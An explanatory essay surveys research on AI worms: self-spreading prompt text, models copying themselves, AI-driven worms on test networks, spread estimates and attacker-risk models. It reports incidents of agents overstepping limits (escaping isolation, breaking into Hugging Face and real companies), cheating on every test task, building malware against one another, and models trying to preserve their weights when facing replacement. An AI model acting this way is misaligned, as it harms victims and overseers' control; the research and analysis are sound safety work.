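The phrase "AI worm" can mean text that AI assistants pass on to one another, or a model that copies its own files to another machine and starts running there. It can also mean an *AI-driven worm*, in which a model works out how to enter each new machine. An AI-driven worm doesn't need a model on every machine it infects, because a small program on one machine can get instructions from a model on another.

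### Text that spreads between assistants

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, named after the 1988 worm. It was a piece of text that made AI email assistants copy it into messages to other people, whose assistants then did the same. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a different threat from a model that copies itself, because the text spreads only through assistants that are already running.

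ILOVEYOU needed people to open an attachment, so cautious staff could keep it out of an office. The spread of a text like Morris II depends on how often AI assistants follow its instructions, so a user's caution helps much less. But a company that runs an assistant for millions of people can change the assistant for all of them at once.

### Models that copy themselves when told to

A language model consists mainly of *weights*, a very large file of numbers. To copy itself, a model with access to a command line has to transfer this file to another machine, install the software that runs the model, and start it. The companies behind Claude and GPT keep these models' weights on their own servers, but anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model.

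In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that a model might have to do to copy itself and keep running, such as obtaining computing power. They concluded that the five leading models they tested were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds in only 7% of tries would meet that standard. The models did the tasks separately, so none had to complete the whole process.

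The same year, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai told 32 AI systems to copy themselves, and 11 succeeded. According to Air and colleagues, one of the models succeeded in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target machine. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an essay about the team's earlier work, objected that the copying involved little more than moving files, running them and checking for errors. It still accepted that the team had plausibly proved the ability, though it considered that ability trivial.

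### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added the step that Fudan had left out, breaking into another machine. In tests published in May 2026, an agent had to find a flaw in a website, take control of the machine behind it, copy a model there and get the copy to answer questions. Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

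| Model | What it copied | Took control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | A Qwen model | 36 of 36 runs | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A Qwen model | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

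The best-known result is the rise from 6% to 81% between Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The difference is too large to be chance, even with only 36 runs per model. Opus 4 took control of the target every time but usually failed to transfer the Qwen files, whereas Opus 4.6 transferred them whenever it broke in. The rise therefore does not show that Claude became better at breaking in, and neither model copied itself.

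Among the models that copied themselves, one of the smaller Qwen models had the highest success rate, at 33%. It needs only a single graphics processor (GPU) to run.

All these rates exclude runs where the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 times, so it copied itself in 19% of the runs it attempted and 7% of all runs. The 19% figure is more relevant to the risk from a determined person, because the refusals were inconsistent and people can remove the safety training from a model they run themselves.

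The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and its successors spread to machines in Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. However, the researchers had chosen the targets in advance, and each copy could find the next target under a name given in the instruction.

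Repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B succeeded less often, producing a working copy in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% at the third step. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three steps, but a real worm could keep trying.

### A worm that worked out its own attacks

In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto released a worm on a whole network of virtual machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 separate runs of seven days each. The 33 machines were set up as servers, office computers and household devices, with a variety of known flaws and insecure settings. The worm had no advance information about which machine had which weakness.

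The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one GPU, to choose its actions. Infected machines that could not run the model sent their queries to machines that could. A comment in Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* that an infected camera becomes "a thinking node" is misleading, because the model ran on other machines.

On average, the worm correctly identified the weaknesses of 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started copies of itself on 20.4. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first.

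The model succeeded in 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine. In most of the failures, it chose a suitable attack but made mistakes in carrying it out. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time, so repeated attempts could make up for many mistakes. But some machines were much harder to take over than others, and on average about ten of the 33 remained uncompromised after a week of attempts.

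Patching is a weaker defence against an AI-driven worm that can exploit many different flaws. Suppose 1,000 machines each have one of 20 flaws, with 50 machines for each flaw. A worm with a single exploit can enter 50 of them, and patching that flaw on all 50 stops it. If an AI-driven worm can use all 20 flaws, the same patch still leaves it 950 targets.

The worm could also exploit flaws disclosed after its model was trained. Guan and colleagues prepared three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and let the worm read the published information about them. It took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Earlier network worms mostly appeared weeks after a patch was released, partly because somebody had to write them. A worm that can read a new announcement and act on it could leave administrators much less time to patch.

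The test network was easier to attack than most real networks. Every machine had at least one usable flaw, all the machines could reach one another, and no security software interfered. For practical reasons, the worm used a shared pool of GPUs instead of the ones it captured, which may have sped it up. In a separate test, the worm installed its own model on captured hardware in 22 of 32 attempts.

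The researchers isolated the network with controls outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them. This mattered because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around obstacles. It could also have altered its own records, so the team checked each infection independently of those records. They left out features that would have helped the worm hide and withheld the details needed to rebuild it.

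Scientific American quotes David Lie, a computer security professor at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved in the study, calling it a "wake-up call". He is not fully independent, since he works at the same university as the team, and they thank him for comments on the manuscript.

### Small models on household devices

The worms at Palisade and Toronto needed at least one machine with a powerful GPU. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, tested whether cheap household devices might be enough. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describes several experiments, each covering a different part of the problem.

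They first connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and split a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) between them because no single box had enough memory for it. The model worked, but Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives its speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a 200-token answer takes about eight and a half minutes.

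Another experiment tested whether a model could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. Earlier copies could also leave notes to help later ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that success at this setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

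In the test of the whole process, the worm started on one of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. It had to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

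A model can be fairly good at every step of a process and still usually fail to complete it. If the process has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35%, and at 98% in 82%. Moderate progress on the individual steps could therefore make a model that usually fails succeed most of the time.

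Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's results on the same simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The test's devices let anyone connect without logging in, so Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound. Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Saxton's own experiment shows how hard it is to find a model that is both small and reliable. He ran a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls some of his home. It generated about 13 tokens a second, faster than he could read, and passed six of eight checks, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. He thought a version four times as large would probably have done better, but it did not fit in the spare memory. He tested the model on only six prompts in one evening, so the result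 is weak evidence about small models in general.

### How fast an AI-driven worm would spread

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to have "a doubling time of days". An outbreak that starts on one machine needs about 16 doublings to reach 75,000, the number of machines that Slammer infected in 2003. The table compares how long this would take at different speeds, assuming the AI-driven worm doubles every three days.

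| Worm | Doubling time | Time to reach 75,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 10 hours |
| Mirai, at its initial speed | 75 minutes | 20 hours |
| AI-driven worm on household devices | 3 days (assumed) | 7 weeks |

These times assume that growth never slows. Slammer and Mirai both actually took longer, although Slammer's true early doubling time was probably nearer six seconds. The last row depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. With a doubling time of one day, the AI-driven worm would need 16 days, and with one week, almost four months.

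Most of the delay would come from running the model, a step Slammer didn't need. The Toronto worm queried its model hundreds of times about each target. If a worm on TV boxes made 300 queries per target and each answer was 200 tokens long, generating the answers at 0.39 tokens a second would take 43 hours.

An AI-driven worm could spread much faster on better hardware. Each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes. If the number of infected machines doubled every hour, it would pass 75,000 in about 16 hours. Palisade's public simulator makes a similar extrapolation, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. But such a worm would need tens of thousands of poorly protected servers with powerful GPUs. Air and colleagues think finding them would probably be the main obstacle, but they did not test this.

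The Toronto results are even harder to extrapolate. The worm took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, and its growth was nearly linear, at roughly three machines a day. At that pace, it would take more than 60 years to reach 75,000 machines. If the growth had instead been exponential, doubling every 30 hours, it would have taken about three weeks. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because a network of 33 machines is too small to show how the worm would spread with plenty of targets.

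Seven weeks would give defenders far more time than they had against Slammer, and most Windows PCs could get a patch well before then. Many household devices would not get one by then, so even a slow worm could infect a very large number of them.

### Soft targets, large files and visible traffic

The most common objection is that the test machines were too easy to break into. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security expert O'Reilly compares Palisade's targets to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues largely accept this. Each of their websites had one simple flaw, no further defences, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers reply that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other research shows models are getting better at breaking in.

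This is a fair reply about copying, but it means the 81% is very weak evidence of the chance of success against a well-protected company. Guan and colleagues have a somewhat stronger case, because they took the weaknesses in their network from lists of flaws and errors that are common or used in real attacks. But they put at least one weakness on every machine, so they did not test how well the worm would find a few weak machines among many strong ones.

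Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, made a similar objection to Anthropic's tests. He pointed out that the researchers' own software started the models, the models had orders to spread, and the target machines required no login. He wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and that it still had not demonstrated the headline's claim.

Kurtzer is right that no small model has completed the whole process. But the lack of a login is more realistic than it sounds, since the Kimwolf botnet also attacked Android devices that had an exposed debugging service. The orders to spread are only a minor weakness in the test, since anyone who released such a worm could give the same orders.

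In Live Science's article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, critics of Palisade's study also point to the huge files and the suspicious traffic. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, almost 300 million times as much as Slammer's single packet. Sending it takes about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and over 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second.

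Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI move files of this size all the time, so one more transfer may not stand out. They add that organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, and the Toronto worm had infected most of its network by then. But many intruders try to stay hidden, and a worm that scans networks and copies enormous files would probably attract attention sooner. The transfers would be most suspicious in places with no reason to run AI models, such as ordinary offices or homes.

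File size is less of an obstacle with smaller models. The one on Saxton's home computer took up only 768 megabytes, which the same home connection could send in about five minutes. So far, however, models small enough to send easily make too many mistakes to spread on their own.

### Whether models would spread without being told to

In all these tests of copying and spreading, researchers told the models what to do. The evidence is mixed on whether a model would spread without being told to. Air and colleagues cite one study in which over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when their work came under pressure, and others in which models tried to save their weights after learning that someone planned to replace or retrain them. But the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, although models' success rate on its self-copying tasks rose from 5%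 to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

In an Anthropic experiment reported in August 2026, three copies of the same Claude model each had to translate a shared program into a different programming language without knowing about the others. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* explains that the experiment imitated conflicts Anthropic had already seen in real use. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, the agents took four hours to create self-replicating malware to use against one another. They also disabled user accounts and tried to hide their code. The task had not called for any of this. The agents seem to have used self-copying code to get their own work done rather than to spread as widely as possible, but the history of worms shows that a program written for a narrow purpose can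 still escape.

The experts in Live Science's article on Palisade worried more about criminals using AI agents than about models acting on their own. Criminal use is the more immediate risk, because a person who wants a worm can tell a model to spread.

### Outside the laboratory

In May 2026, O'Reilly knew of no AI worm like Palisade's outside a laboratory. That was one expert's knowledge before the Toronto and Anthropic studies came out. A worm that spread slowly and quietly might also have gone unnoticed.

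Attackers have already used AI agents to break into organisations. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People still made four to six important decisions in each operation, and the agent did not copy itself to victims' machines.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages, propagated by itself on the open internet, but its creators had programmed how it would spread, so no AI model had to work out an attack on each victim.

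## How far the precedent carries over to AI agents

The history of worms can support both a warning and a reassurance about AI agents. The argument has four steps:

1. Very many people are able to release a self-spreading program.
2. At least a few of them are careless or want to do damage.
3. One release is enough, because nobody can call the copies back.
4. Releases therefore kept happening, but society absorbed the damage.

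If agents resemble worms in all four respects, somebody will sooner or later release a harmful one, and most victims will be working again within days. If the resemblance holds only in the first three, a harmful release is just as likely, but the precedent gives no reason to expect a quick recovery.

### How many people could do it

Halstead and Righetti have put numbers on the first two steps for people who deliberately build a worm with an AI model's help. They sort attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and estimate for each class

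expected damage per year = capability × willingness × damage

*Capability* is the chance that a member of the class can build a worm that destroys data on many machines, which requires writing an elite exploit and then finishing the worm. *Willingness* is the chance that at least one member would release such a worm within a year if able, and *damage* is the cost of one attack.

The median estimate of the chance that at least one hobbyist is willing is 90% among experts and 99% among forecasters, but both groups put the chance that a hobbyist can write an elite exploit at roughly zero, so the product is also roughly zero. Even the 99% estimate requires very few willing hobbyists. If a million people decide independently, an average of about five willing people is enough for a 99% chance that there is at least one.

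The model gives a more interesting result for individual professional hackers, who may number 10,000 to 100,000. The first row of this table uses Halstead and Righetti's median estimates. The damage is set at $10 billion per attack, roughly the cost of NotPetya.

| | Can write the exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
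| No further AI progress | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% | $0.7 million |
| AI helps with the exploit | 25% | 8% | 85% | 1.7% | $170 million |
| AI also does the rest | 25% | 100% | 85% | 21% | $2.1 billion |

The 25% comes from a scenario called Elite Exploit Uplift, in which a study finds that AI enables a quarter of these hackers to write elite exploits with three months of full-time work. This alone raises the risk 250-fold. The last row also assumes that the AI can do everything else. Halstead and Righetti think a model that good at exploits would probably help with the other tasks, so the second row may be too low.

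In the model, everyone in a class is equally able, so 25% means a one-in-four chance that all of them can write the exploit. Abilities might instead vary, with 2% of the hackers (8% of a quarter) able to do the whole job. The chance that nobody in the full group is willing is 15%, so the chance that nobody in this 2% is willing is 0.15^0.02, or 96.3%. That leaves a 3.7% chance of an attack, about twice the figure in the second row. Treating everyone as equally able affects the result much less than the assumptions about what AI can do.

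Without further AI progress, Halstead and Righetti's medians for all five classes imply about a 4% chance of an attack per year, with states accounting for 98% of it. This may be too low, since there were two such attacks from 2009 to 2025, a rate of about 13% a year. Either way, lone authors add hardly any risk until AI gives them the exploit.

### What the survey found

The experts and forecasters took part in a pilot survey that Halstead and Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The forecasters had scored highly in tournaments on world politics. Of the 33 people invited, 13 forecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025. A second round the following winter drew 13 forecasters but only four experts. Participants received about $700 on average, along with a 16-page version of the study that left out its probability estimates.

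| Median answer for 2026 | No further AI progress | With Elite Exploit Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, forecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Total expected damage, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, forecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The two groups roughly agreed that uplift would multiply the risk by two to five. The dollar amounts are less believable. Halstead and Righetti reject the baseline totals as implausible because those totals are about ten times what the historical record suggests. The sample was also small and made up of experts who happened to be available, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study.

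The survey's median expert expected uplift in 2031 or 2032, and its median forecaster expected it in 2029 or 2030 (the study gives both dates for each group). In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two from the same flaws in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now consider the survey's forecasts conservative and find it hard to rule out that a freely available Mythos-level model without safeguards would meet their definition of uplift.

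The study also leaves out worms that change their own code after release. Those may need less powerful exploits, so they could become dangerous earlier than in the model.

### Agents that exceed their task

Robert Morris knew that his program would enter other people's computers, but someone who gives an AI agent a loosely worded task may not intend it to do so.

In May 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files, but it could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to break into the service that supplied its software packages to reach the internet. The attempt failed, and nothing in the task had called for it.

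Agents got much further in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but from 8 July some reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold solutions to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

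The break-in prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations. In each exercise, Claude was asked to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

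| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used login details stolen from a security company | Decided that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

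The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, since Claude had been told that everything was simulated. It revised this view in a later assessment, finding that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. The model that stopped may have done so by luck, because it usually went on attacking when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the run. Anthropic also found a fourth case, from January 2026.

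These incidents are good evidence that an agent can go far beyond what its operators intended, but much weaker evidence that agents would try to spread. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued any goal beyond its exercise, and Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment. The OpenAI agents passed one another stolen login details and other useful information, which helped the attack grow, but they did so to do better on a test.

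### What it means that laboratories ran them

These agents belonged to well-funded companies with security staff, and their tests were supposed to be sealed off. If such companies can lose control of an agent, the chance of an accident no longer depends almost entirely on the least careful people, to whom the argument from precedent attributes most of the risk. That strengthens the second step, much as the runaway worm at Xerox did.

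Unlike most hobbyists, the laboratories had also ordered highly capable models to attack and switched off the safeguards that come with the public versions. According to Anthropic, the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three original intrusions. A person who asks a commercial agent to tidy a spreadsheet is therefore much less likely to cause such an incident. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no such filter unless they install one.

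The three original cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic checked. This rate can't be applied to everyday use, because four of the six runs came from the same exercise and ordinary tasks do not tell an agent to break into anything. Still, a rare failure matters more as people run more agents, since a million similar runs at that rate would produce about 43 intrusions.

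The failures were also not independent, although the simple formula for the chance of at least one release assumes they are. The testing company Irregular had built the exercises in which Claude reached the internet. OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration in a test run by Irregular also let OpenAI's models onto the internet. One supplier's mistakes can thus affect several laboratories at once. Better isolation would not have prevented every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions there.

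### Whether anyone can call an agent back

A worm needs nothing from its author after release, but an AI agent needs a model and the computing power to run it. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can stop the agent by cutting off its access, whereas hardly any worm author could stop a worm once it was released.

But the company has to notice the problem before it can switch the agents off. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. According to OpenAI, staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents reached the internet on 8 July. OpenAI could have switched them off at any time after that, but it began to contain them only 12 days later, on 20 July, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.

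Companies can also try to keep dangerous models away from careless or malicious people, but this may not work for long. Anthropic initially limited Mythos to selected organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) cites a report that members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day the company announced the limited release. They reportedly did not use it for hacking.

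None of this control applies to open-weight models. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to run such a model on the machines it captures, so no provider can refuse its requests or close its account. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July 2026, would be limited in the same way. It would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models on government orders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but developers can't shut off copies that people have already downloaded.

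The need for computing power still makes such a worm easier to fight than Slammer, because every copy of Slammer could spread on its own. Disconnecting a captured machine that runs the model would also stop the worm on weaker devices that rely on that machine, at least until they connected to another.

### Whether patching still works

Against a worm that devises a new attack for each target, as Guan and colleagues argue, a patch closes only one route of many.

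An AI worm's ability to change its approach is a real difference, but the history of worms suggests it matters less than it might seem. Mail filters and firewalls did much to end the outbreaks of the early 2000s, and because they block whole kinds of attack, they should also help against a worm that adapts. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into isolated parts, since even an adaptive worm can't attack a machine it can't reach. They also suggest adapting their worm to find and fix weaknesses, though defenders would have to keep it from overloading the networks it was meant to protect, as Welchia did.

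An adaptive agent is most dangerous where such barriers are missing, as on many household devices. But having many exploits instead of one matters less there, because even a fixed list of passwords was enough for Mirai to cause a huge outbreak.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use AI to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Fourteen were severe, equal to about a fifth of the severe vulnerabilities Mozilla had fixed in the previous year.

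Attackers benefit sooner, though, because a patch protects nobody until people install it. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 newly disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. They estimate that it takes two weeks to three months for 90% of users of popular software to install a patch. Defenders lose most of the time they used to have when a model can do the hardest part of writing a worm in half an hour.

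They therefore expect a freely released model of this kind to increase the risk for the first few weeks or months. After that, the balance is less clear. Attackers can't prevent developers from using the same model to check new software before selling it, and the benefits might begin to show after 6 to 12 months as new versions replace old ones.

Giving defenders the model first would make use of this advantage. In the survey, the median expert and the median forecaster both thought that a four-month head start for selected companies would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release. But several participants doubted that four months would be enough to fix everything the model found. A head start also helps only the organisations selected for it. Microsoft and Google often have the same models as attackers, but hospitals and small software projects have them less often. The programmer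 Simon Willison considers the attack on Hugging Face the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case for relying on defences. They argue that trying to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands is brittle, because the knowledge needed to build it is widespread and the cost keeps falling. If the restrictions fail once, a society that relies on them has little else to protect it. They prefer many overlapping defences at the places where attacks do harm. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but a mail provider can block the fraudulent message whoever or whatever wrote it. They also point out that earlier automated tools for finding software flaws helped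 defenders more than attackers.

The record of worms largely supports them, since better default settings and filters worked much better than prosecuting authors or withdrawing toolkits.

The best reply is that society absorbed these releases partly because the people most willing to release worms lacked the best tools. Teenagers and other amateurs released worms freely, but few of their worms destroyed data, and most used fairly weak ways of breaking in. States had much better exploits but usually had reasons not to use them in a worm, such as the risk of retaliation or of damage to their own allies. AI could give tools like these to people who lack that restraint. Several survey participants made a similar point, adding that less skilled attackers would be more likely to cause enormous damage by accident.

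WannaCry and NotPetya, which used leaked NSA exploits, are the closest precedents for that combination. Society recovered from them too, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this as evidence of resilience. But there were only two attacks, within two months, and they used exploits from a single leak after a patch was already available. If any capable hacker could produce new exploits of that quality, defenders might face such attacks repeatedly, sometimes before a patch was available.

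Resilience also takes time to build. Windows XP got its safer default settings more than five years after Melissa, and a year later many computers still lacked them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. That is plausible for hospitals and factories, but a lone attacker needs no one else's approval and can use a new model on the day it comes out. The case for resilience is therefore weakest in the first months after a much more capable model becomes freely available, before defenders have caught up, and for the millions of devices that nobody maintains and that don't update themselves.
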